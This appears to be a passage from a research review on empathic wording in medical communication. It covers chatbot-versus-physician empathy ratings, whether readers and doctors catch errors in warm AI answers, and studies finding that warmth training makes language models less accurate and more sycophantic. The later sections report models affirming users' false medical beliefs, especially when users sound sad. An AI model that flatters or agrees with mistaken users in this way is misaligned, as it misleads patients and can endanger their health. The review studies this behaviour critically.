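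Ranking by share also hides differences in quantity. The physicians' replies averaged 194 words, ChatGPT's 477 and Gemini's 889. If a tenth of each reply were compassionate, the average physician's reply would contain about 19 words of compassion, ChatGPT's 48 and Gemini's 89.

The paper's examples suggest that the physicians' and chatbot's sympathetic wording differed in quality. Physicians often wrote stock phrases such as "I understand your concern" or "I hope this helps", which would suit almost any message. One chatbot reply included "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated", which names particular feelings. Such specific wording could show readers that the author has paid attention to their message. But nobody rated these replies for empathy, so the study can't show whether readers respond to specific feelings, to the number of sympathetic sentences or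 to neither. The researchers also deleted greetings such as "Hi, Welcome" from the physicians' replies, which removed a little of their warmth.

*AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a September 2026 news item from the Center to Advance Palliative Care, reports on a study in which 72.4% of people with cancer preferred AI-written empathic statements to those of palliative care physicians, who treat the symptoms and stress of serious illness. The statements had a standard length, so word count is unlikely to explain the preference. The AI's statements were more positive, which the researchers identified as a possible reason.

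More positive wording can change the clinical content, though, as with the positive messages in the consultation trials. A patient could reasonably infer a different prognosis from "there is a lot we can still do" than from "we will keep you comfortable". Positive language also can't explain every chatbot's lead. In the replies that Burns and colleagues coded, hope was among the top three categories in 27 of ChatGPT's replies, fewer than the 30 from physicians and 42 from Gemini.

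### Experiments that change only the wording

Researchers have rarely tested two versions of a medical text for patients that give the same facts in different words. Nobody seems to have changed only a name or a single verb in a patient's summary and compared the empathy ratings, although readers in the Australian survey mentioned those details.

Experiments with medical chatbots come closest to separating wording from medical content. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* describes an experiment in which two versions of a chatbot gave the same medical information and led users through the same steps. One version also named the user's likely feelings ("It sounds like you may be feeling worried"), called the concern understandable and phrased its suggestions supportively. The other phrased its questions and recommendations neutrally.

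The researchers modelled this design on an earlier experiment by Seitz. They report that Seitz found that adding empathic expressions to a medical chatbot's replies made it seem warmer, and that this warmth increased trust and people's intention to use it. This is the most direct support for the idea that wording alone can improve how people see a medical text, but the experiment measured perceived warmth, which is only part of perceived empathy. Adding empathic expressions also makes a reply longer, so a fair test would need a third version with the same number of extra words but no empathy in them.

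*Health Inquiry with AI* (2026) draws on an experiment in mainland China in which 48 participants discussed imaginary health problems with a chatbot that expressed empathy in words, in images, in both or not at all. The original experiment measured perceived empathy and trust, while the 2026 paper analyses how participants wrote to the chatbot. Using imaginary problems protects people's privacy, but someone who is not worried may care less about comforting words.

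Adding empathy to a text doesn't always raise its ratings. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared chatbots that coached people over a long period to be more physically active. One followed a framework for clinical empathy, another used a more general kind of empathy and a third expressed none. Participants may not have consciously noticed the difference, but those whose coach used clinical empathy became willing to follow its advice and confident in their own abilities faster than the others, and fewer of them dropped out.

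If that result holds up, a high empathy rating might reflect a pleasant template that does little for the patient, and wording that does help might not raise the rating. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments make it plausible that people would not notice something that was influencing them. Still, coaching over many conversations is very different from a single message about a test result.

Some experiments change more than the tone of a reply. In *Neuroscience on breaking bad news*, 93 medical students and 15 people with breast cancer read a doctor's replies in six situations, such as hair loss and fear of death, and answered questions about emotion and trust. The replies came in five versions, with different versions emphasising information, empathy or authority. A reply that emphasises information probably also contains more of it, so this design can't isolate the effect of wording.

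Language models now make it easy to produce matched versions of a text. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) had models edit physicians' replies to 163 messages from men after prostate cancer surgery, with instructions to add empathy without changing the meaning. In one example, a patient asked when he could ride a bike again. The edited reply kept the physician's terse recommendation and also acknowledged the patient's situation. A reply that a model wrote from scratch was warmer than the physician's but contained medical errors.

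The researchers checked each edit for lost and added facts. Fact-Recall is the share of medical facts in the original that remain in the edited version, and Fact-Precision is the share of facts in the edited version that the original supports. If a physician's reply contains four facts and the edited version keeps them all but adds an unsupported fifth, recall is 4/4 and precision is 4/5.

Luo and colleagues report that editing made the replies more empathetic and preserved the facts better than having a model write the whole reply. But language models, not human raters, scored the empathy, so the scores are weak evidence of how patients would respond. A clinical expert also found inaccuracies or speculation in some of the first edits, and the researchers had to tighten their instructions. Anyone who uses a model to vary the tone of a medical text therefore needs to check that the content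 has stayed the same.

The intensive care study of end-of-life explanations reversed these roles by having physicians revise a model's drafts. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports that health professionals rated the revised drafts much higher for empathy than either the physicians' own explanations or the unrevised drafts. An estimated 85% of ratings for the revised drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 43% for the physicians' explanations and 42% for the AI's. This suggests that an AI's usual wording isn't enough to earn a high score, since the unrevised drafts did no better than the physicians' explanations. The physicians may have added substance that the drafts lacked, but revision can also change phrasing and length, so the study can't show which change raised the ratings.

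## Whether readers notice errors in well-worded answers

Most of the texts in these comparisons were broadly accurate, so the results can't show how readers respond when good wording comes with bad advice. Researchers have tested this by showing answers with known errors to members of the public, community health workers in India and doctors reviewing drafts. Readers seem to catch many errors that conflict with what they already know, and to miss many of the others.

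### Inaccurate answers from GPT-3

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate by choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed an answer as high accuracy if no physician chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". They classed 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

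The researchers recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments. Each participant read ten questions, each with one reply drawn from a pool of 30 doctors' replies, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each reply and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 participants imagined being the patient and judged the replies without knowing who had written them. They answered yes or no on validity and used a scale from 1 to 5 for the other questions.

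| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the reply valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Understood the reply | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies, and slightly lower on all three measures than the high-accuracy AI answers. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly among the three types of answer (p = 0.094).

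Kind wording probably doesn't explain these ratings. GPT-3's answers were short and plain, averaging 40 to 44 words compared with the doctors' 47, and a computer analysis found no significant difference in emotional tone or reading ease. Participants still found the AI answers easier to understand, and the paper's examples suggest this is because the doctors often wrote in fragments and made spelling mistakes. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to, and a reader who knows nothing about lungs would have no reason to prefer the doctor's answer.

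The "low accuracy" label covers more than plain errors, since an answer received it even if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes". The physicians who set the labels also seem to have known that the answers were AI-written. In a further test by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew the source marked the AI answers down, while those who did not know it found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI answers and the doctors' replies. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been more accurate than their label suggests, and the participants who accepted them less mistaken than they appear. Shekar and colleagues describe the advice as potentially harmful, but the labels recorded only its accuracy.

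GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is older than the ChatGPT version in the forum study, so the 44% figure doesn't show how often current models make mistakes. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings about readers to apply to newer models, which can still produce false statements. That is reasonable for errors that readers lack the knowledge to catch, but newer models may make different kinds of errors, which could be harder or easier to spot.

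### Fifteen answers about common symptoms

Readers were much more discerning in *But it sounded confident*, by Denecke and Gabarron (2026). The researchers used an AI tool to write 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. They classed the advice as accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five. For each conversation, 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, rated on a 7-point scale how far they agreed that the advice was accurate, that the chatbot sounded confident and that they would follow it.

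After adjustment for age, gender, health literacy and earlier use of chatbots, trust was 2.0 points lower for inaccurate advice, a third of the scale's range. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, trust in high- and low-accuracy AI answers differed by 0.2 points on a 5-point scale, a twentieth of the range.

The type of error may explain much of the contrast. One inaccurate answer told a person with worsening heartburn to ignore it, because "Heartburn is never dangerous". Only 11.3% of participants agreed that this was accurate. Most adults have heard that chest discomfort can be serious, and the word "never" makes the claim easier to doubt. The inaccurate answer about the headache was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", with advice to rest and drink water. A friend might give the same answer, and 35.7% thought it was accurate. GPT-3, by contrast, had answered questions that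 few readers know anything about, such as whether medical cannabis interacts with particular heart drugs.

The survey has several limitations. Denecke and Gabarron decided themselves which advice was accurate, without having a clinician check it. Everyone saw the scenarios in the same order and had to judge accuracy 15 times, so participants may have become more suspicious as they went along. Patients reading advice at home are not asked to judge its accuracy, so they may be less alert to errors than the participants were.

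Denecke and Gabarron also conclude that tone had little influence. By tone they mean whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative, not how warm it sounded, so we can't infer from their finding whether a kind reply hides errors. The finding is also weak evidence about confidence, because participants did not rate the answers written to sound confident as more confident (4.87 out of 7 on average) than those written to sound tentative (4.98).

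People rated accurate advice as more confident than inaccurate advice, with averages of 5.36 and 4.05, although three of the five inaccurate answers were meant to sound confident. They may have heard confidence in advice they already believed, which would be a halo effect from content to style. The researchers also did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimers. For example, more people believed the two tentative wrong answers than the three confident ones, but the two sets contained different mistakes, so tone may not explain the difference.

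Explicit signals of confidence also seem to have little effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, and those effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever indicator they saw.

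### How well readers tell right from wrong

A reader can accept every correct answer by accepting everything, or avoid every mistake by rejecting everything, without being able to tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, provides separate measures of how well people distinguish two things and how readily they say yes.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how correct it is. Accurate answers seem more correct on average, but impressions vary, so some inaccurate answers seem more correct than some accurate ones. In the simplest version, the impressions from accurate and inaccurate answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The reader accepts any answer that seems correct enough to pass some cut-off.

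The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the reader's sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"). To calculate it, researchers need the share of accurate answers that readers accept, H, and the share of inaccurate answers that they accept, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z is the inverse of Φ, so z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. If readers accept right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0. The position of the cut-off, called the criterion, is c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]. Readers lean towards accepting answers when c is negative and towards rejecting them when c is positive.

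In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, an average of 75.2% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 22.6% agreed that an inaccurate answer was accurate. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well participants told the two apart, and here it is z(0.752) − z(0.226) = 0.68 − (−0.75) = 1.43. The criterion is 0.04, so participants had almost no bias towards calling answers accurate or inaccurate. The same model predicts that participants shown one accurate and one inaccurate answer side by side would pick the accurate one Φ(1.43/√2) ≈ 84% of the time.

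This calculation counts a neutral response as not accepting the advice. If a neutral response counts as acceptance, H rises to 86.4% and F to 42.1%. Sensitivity changes little, to 1.30, but the criterion falls to −0.45. The same people look much more trusting, but nearly as good at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

Sensitivity also depends on which errors researchers choose. d′ would have been about 1.9 if every inaccurate answer had been as easy to reject as the one about heartburn, and about 1.0 if every one had been as plausible as the one about the headache. The d′ of 1.43 therefore applies to these readers and these 15 answers, and is not a general measure of how well the public detects medical errors.

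In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones to be valid. They were poor at telling the two kinds of answer apart (d′ = 0.52) and very ready to accept both (criterion = −1.39). Some of the low-accuracy answers may have been partly right, though, which would make participants seem worse at telling them apart than they were.

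### More accepting or less discerning

Warm wording could lead people to accept more wrong answers, either by making them more likely to believe any answer or by making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table shows an invented example of each effect, starting from Denecke and Gabarron's results.

| | Accept accurate advice | Accept inaccurate advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
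| Before any change in wording | 75% | 23% | 1.43 |
| Warmth makes readers more accepting | 84% | 33% | 1.43 |
| Warmth makes readers less discerning | 69% | 31% | 1.00 |

Acceptance of inaccurate advice rises by a similar amount in both examples, but acceptance of accurate advice rises in one and falls in the other. An experiment that used only inaccurate advice therefore could not distinguish them.

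Whether warmth makes patients more accepting or less discerning also matters in practice. Suppose a thousand patients each receive a message and 20 of the messages are wrong. If warmth makes patients more accepting, as in the table, about 88 more of them will accept correct advice and two more will accept a mistake. A clinic might consider that worthwhile if the mistakes are minor, but not if one of them could be fatal. If warmth makes patients less discerning, it has no such benefit, because more of them will accept mistakes and fewer will accept good advice.

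*The Decision to Verify*, by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), comes closest to directly testing whether readers notice errors in well-worded answers, although its questions were not medical. The researchers asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each, getting three right and three wrong. About half the participants saw neutral answers. The rest saw those answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing offer to explore the topic further. The rewriting kept the facts the same, whereas training a model to be warm could also change its facts.

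When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose its answer (p = 0.030), which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%. When the chatbot was right, warmth increased the odds almost as much, by a factor of 1.9 (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues present the first result as evidence that warmth increases overreliance, meaning acceptance of incorrect AI answers. Together, though, the two results look more like a greater willingness to accept any answer than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

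The study was small and both estimates are imprecise, so it may have missed some loss of discernment. The analysis also adjusted for how confident participants felt and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. If warmth influenced those judgements, the adjustment would hide part of its effect. The warm answers had extra words as well as a different tone. The neutral chatbot scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one scored 5.66, so the experiment compared two fairly friendly chatbots.

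Warmth did not significantly reduce checking. Participants could search the web or consult other AI tools. Most either checked habitually or not at all: 82 people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who already trusted chatbots checked such sites less. Participants who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with a wrong answer.

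### A colleague's advice and the health department's

The source a chatbot cites can have a larger effect than its friendliness. For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women support mothers and newborns in their own villages, often with limited training and supervision. Each looked at pictures of WhatsApp conversations with four chatbots that gave the same advice in different ways.

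A neutral chatbot, asked when to give the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, said only that it should be given at birth. Another said that 84% of health workers in the area did this. A third attributed the advice to Radhika, a fellow health worker nearby, and a fourth cited health department guidelines. The chatbots also had different names and pictures.

The workers then decided whether to follow advice in four scenarios, two routine and two more difficult, such as a family resisting a hospital birth. About half the advice was wrong. The table combines the routine and difficult scenarios, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

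| Source of the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2.7 |
| None (neutral) | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) | 0.9 |
| Most local health workers | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) | 0.3 |
| One fellow health worker | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | −0.5 |

The workers followed correct advice at similar rates whatever its source, but their response to wrong advice varied widely. In the difficult scenarios, all 16 who received wrong advice in a fellow worker's name said they would follow it. Unlike with the warm chatbot, the workers did not become more accepting of advice in general. The negative d′ is probably due to chance, since it is hard to see why anyone would prefer wrong advice. The groups were small, and the fall in discernment compared with the neutral chatbot was not statistically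 significant (p = 0.095), but the improvement with the health department chatbot was (p = 0.040).

Wadhwa and colleagues attribute the difference largely to comfort and formality. One worker said agreeing with the friendly chatbot was "just a quick yes". Another said the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew.

However, the framing was more than a stylistic cue, because the messages also made different factual claims. A worker can compare a statement about official guidelines with her training, but she can't check what a colleague did. The claim about the colleague could also be true even when the advice is bad. In the scenario about hospital birth, the wrong version described a health worker who stopped counselling a family after it resisted, which some workers probably do. Messages that reminded workers of their training had a further advantage, since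 the difficult scenarios drew on the official training guides.

The workers preferred the chatbot whose mistakes they almost always followed. It told stories about colleagues and won 53 of its 61 comparisons with the others, while the health department's chatbot won 11. Some workers found its official style cold and said they would hesitate to ask it about sensitive subjects such as menstruation. Their preferences would therefore have been a poor guide to safety, but an evaluation based only on error detection would have chosen a chatbot that they might avoid using.

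### The Doctor Fox lectures

A 1973 study by Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly examined a similar problem in teaching. An actor introduced as Dr Fox gave a lively lecture with almost no real content, but audiences rated it favourably. The researchers argued that an expressive speaker could seduce people into believing they had learned something, and critics of student ratings of teachers have cited the study ever since.

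In a later experiment, 207 students watched lectures that varied in how engaging the delivery was and how much material they covered, according to an abstract reprinted by Discover Magazine. The students then rated the lecture and took a 26-question test. They gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but their ratings did not reflect how much the lecture covered when the delivery was engaging.

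In signal detection terms, the engaging delivery seems to have made the ratings both higher and less sensitive to content. But the same pattern could appear if ratings were so close to the top of the scale that better content had little room to raise them. Students who saw the engaging lectures also did better on the test, so the delivery did more than distract them. A clear and friendly medical message might likewise help a patient remember advice, whether it is correct or mistaken.

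The original study may show less than its fame suggests. Peer and Babad repeated it with the original video in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* to look for another explanation, and concluded that they could rule out "educational seduction". People can enjoy a lecture and give it high marks without believing they learned much from it. Similarly, a patient who calls a medical message caring has not necessarily accepted its advice, so researchers need to ask about both.

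### Doctors who check AI drafts

Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients usually rely on a clinician to find the mistakes. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that the physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the flawed drafts. Each flawed draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed the problems in all four.

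Nevertheless, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were empathetic and 70% that they were accurate. A halo effect could have contributed to the missed errors, but the study can't show this because every physician reviewed drafts in the AI's usual style. To test it, researchers could remove the sympathetic sentences from half the flawed drafts and see whether physicians catch more of the errors in those drafts.

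Physicians may also miss errors for other reasons. A physician reading a finished draft may check what it says without thinking about what it leaves out. Some errors are also matters of judgement. The Hannover doctors, for example, disagreed about which answers on medicines contained mistakes. Because no physicians in the simulation wrote replies from scratch, we don't know how many errors their own messages would have contained.

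Doctors may be more careful when a real patient will read the reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients in a health system where some physicians had access to GPT-4 drafts. Those with access spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. In the examples, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest. Some welcomed the added empathy, and others found the tone too nice. At least some physicians evidently judged the tone and the medical content separately.

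Heavy editing doesn't prove that doctors catch the errors that matter, because they can rewrite most of a draft and still overlook a wrong dose. A record of edits doesn't show the errors they missed, so researchers have to plant errors in drafts or have someone else check the messages that doctors send.

Checking AI drafts also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, for which researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies. Danielle Bitterman, who worked on an earlier study of AI drafts, told TechTarget that human review is essential but "isn't a single solution", because clinicians could miss more errors as they come to rely on the technology.

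Signal detection also requires measuring how often doctors change medical advice that was already correct, not just how often they miss errors. A physician who rewrote every draft would miss few errors but save no time. Researchers could count these unnecessary changes in the other 14 drafts in the simulation. With both figures, a hospital could tell whether its doctors needed to be more suspicious of drafts in general or needed help catching particular errors, for example through a prompt to check the patient's current medicines.

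## Whether making text warmer makes it less accurate

Readers' failure to notice errors matters less if warm text contains no more errors than plain text. Whether it contains more may depend on the method used to make it warm. A developer can train a model to write warmly, which could change the answers it gives, or someone can settle the facts first and have a model reword them. Researchers have found that both methods can reduce accuracy, but inaccuracies from rewording are easier to find and prevent because the new text can be compared with the original.

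### Five models trained to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested what happens when developers train a model to be warm. They define warmth to include seeming trustworthy as well as friendly and well-intentioned.

The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply with more empathy, validation and informal language, instructing it to keep the exact meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, training them further on the rewritten conversations so that their replies would resemble the examples. The models were Meta's Llama-8b and Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen-32b and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

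Both versions of each model then answered four sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Disinfo tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories, and MedQA contains questions from medical exams. The researchers reworded the MedQA questions to sound like a user's own, so that "a 15-year-old boy" might become the user's brother. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

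The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the questions. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 percentage points, a relative increase of 60.3%. The relative increase is so large partly because the original models made few errors on some question sets. For example, a rise of five percentage points would double an error rate of 5%.

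The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points. This is higher than the average for any of the four sets, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which means something different. A chatbot that answers 80% of questions correctly would fall to 50% if it lost 30 percentage points, but to 56% if it became 30% less accurate.

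### Sad users and mistaken users

Patients rarely phrase questions the way exams do, so the researchers also added personal statements to the questions. Some expressed an emotion, some expressed closeness or deference to the chatbot, and some described the stakes. In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
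|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from separate analyses, and the gap on plain questions was 6.8 points in one of them. Sadness widened the gap by 60% in relative terms, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. All these results are averages over the four sets of questions, so the effect on medical answers alone could be larger or smaller.

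Agreeing with a user who is wrong is a form of sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues measured it by asking the same question with and without the user's wrong belief, to separate the belief's effect from errors the model would have made anyway. Warm models were about 40% more likely, in relative terms, than the original models to affirm a wrong belief.

A web page about the study, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models will call the idea a hoax. A warmer model might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". Someone who believed that coughing helps could delay calling an ambulance.

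A patient who keeps arguing is a harder test than one who mentions a mistaken belief once. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on chatbots' habits of speech, describes a study by Kim and colleagues that tested ten models in medical conversations with a user who pushed back increasingly hard. How well the models resisted depended on the clinical task and on how they responded to the pressure. The models also ranked differently than in SycEval, another test of sycophancy, so a developer can't assume that a model with a good general score will maintain a diagnosis when a user disputes it.

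### Tests of other explanations

Any further training can damage a model, so the accuracy losses might have had nothing to do with warmth. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models' general abilities. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was Llama-8b, the smallest model, whose MMLU score fell by 8.6 percentage points.

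Warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth on errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 percentage points.

The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. They were significantly lower than the warm models' error rates in 79% of conditions. If the training process itself had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have made them too.

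This is strong evidence, but the cold models were also briefer and more direct than the warm ones, which might itself improve accuracy. The researchers also had to train the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate, so that each training step changed the model less, because its training was less stable. They left out Llama-8b, the model most likely to have been degraded by the training itself.

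Finally, the researchers told three of the original models to be warm, without training them further. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than with training. The largest drops, 14 percentage points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated a wrong belief.

### Why warmth might cost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the trade-off from people, who often soften hard truths or tell white lies to spare someone's feelings. A model trained on human writing could learn to associate warm language with a reluctance to contradict, so making its language warmer would also make it more likely to agree.

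Another possibility is that developers taught models to agree. Many developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, an answer that matches a user's stated view often gets a higher rating. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes research in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots, although using them made people less empathetic and more convinced that they were right.

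These findings show that raters could have taught models to agree, but not that this is why warm models make more errors. The warmth training used no ratings, so the problem can appear even when developers don't reward agreement while making a model warm. But all five models had already been through their developers' own training, which commonly uses ratings. A better test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to give the same warmth training to a model that has only learned to predict text. If that model also became less accurate, human writing would be a more likely source of the problem than ratings.

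The pattern of errors only slightly helps to decide between the two explanations. People find it hard to be blunt with a sad friend, which fits the larger effect of sadness, but closeness to the chatbot had no such effect. Neither explanation easily accounts for the extra errors on plain MedQA questions, where the user has no mistaken belief to protect. The rise on MedQA was the largest of the four, which suggests that something besides reluctance to contradict people contributed.

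### The case that training data is to blame

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) propose that accuracy falls because the conversations used for training are too unlike the test questions. Training on casual chat could make a model worse at exams whatever the tone of the replies.

They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained two versions of each of three small models, one on the original replies and one on warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy on MedQA and on Medical-o1, a set of open-ended medical reasoning questions.

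| Model | MedQA, original replies | MedQA, warm replies | Medical-o1, original replies | Medical-o1, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2 points | −3 points | −1 point | −2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −3 points | −4 points | −12 points | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −10 points | −9 points | −10 points | −10 points |

On average, MedQA accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points after training on the original replies and 5.3 after training on the warm ones. On Medical-o1, it fell by 7.7 and 8.7 points. Each set had only 500 to 700 questions, so the small differences between original and warm replies could easily be due to chance. For these models, nearly all the loss in accuracy seems to have come from training on the conversations rather than from their warmth.

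Differences in model size and training data may explain why this result differs from the Nature paper's. The cold models that kept their accuracy in that paper were Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, all much larger than the models Shi and colleagues trained. The amount of training data also differed about tenfold between the two studies. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any further training, while larger ones may lose it mainly when the training makes them warm. Testing this would require training both small and large models on cold, warm and unchanged replies in the same experiment.

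Shi and colleagues also did not repeat the test in which users stated a false belief. They tested sycophancy by asking for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, where a model can agree with the user without making a factual error.

In a further experiment, they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, including medical ones. On average, warm replies then had no effect on MedQA accuracy. But training on similar questions could have hidden a loss in accuracy, and this time there was no version with a neutral tone throughout.

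The same experiment provides some evidence against the paper's title. Honesty fell by 9 to 23 percentage points in all three warm models on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Models trained to use a tone suited to each subject did better in every case. However, the test has only 125 questions, and in the earlier experiment the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original replies.

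Instructions alone could also reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the warmth instructions from the Nature study, its score fell from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA and from 43.4% to 21.7% on Medical-o1. This involved no training, so unsuitable training data can't explain the drops. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, lost only 2.4 points on MedQA and gained 2.4 on Medical-o1. The same instructions also raised Llama's maths score from 39.0% to 64.6%, so they must have changed more than its tone.

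Another prompt instructed the models to be warm where appropriate but never to sacrifice a correct answer for warmth. Both models did slightly better on the medical questions with this prompt than with a plain one. Their empathy scores on a counselling test rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 points with the full warmth instructions. Asking for moderate warmth and putting accuracy first may therefore avoid most of the loss of accuracy.

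Emotional messages can also reduce the accuracy of a model that hasn't been trained to be warmer. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. The accuracy of the warm version trained on similar questions fell only from 53% to 49%.

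The effect of a friendly persona also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 models of up to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The agreeable persona increased sycophancy much more in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B than in GPT-OSS 20B, OpenAI's open model. None of these studies retrained a leading model from late 2026, so the size of any effect in current chatbots is unknown.

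### Adding warmth to settled facts

A hospital can use a warm model without letting it decide what to tell a patient. In their study of replies to men after prostate surgery, Luo and colleagues had models edit what physicians had written. To measure recall and precision, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash split the original and edited replies into separate medical facts, leaving out expressions of sympathy, and check each fact against the other version.

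The physicians' 163 replies contained 934 facts. With simple editing instructions, all four models lost some of them and added others.

| Editing model | Original facts kept | Unsupported facts in the edited replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 (91.5%) | 113 of 1,194 (9.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 743 (79.6%) | 260 of 1,230 (21.1%) |
| Mistral 7B | 732 (78.4%) | 320 of 1,373 (23.3%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 744 (79.7%) | 355 of 1,429 (24.8%) |

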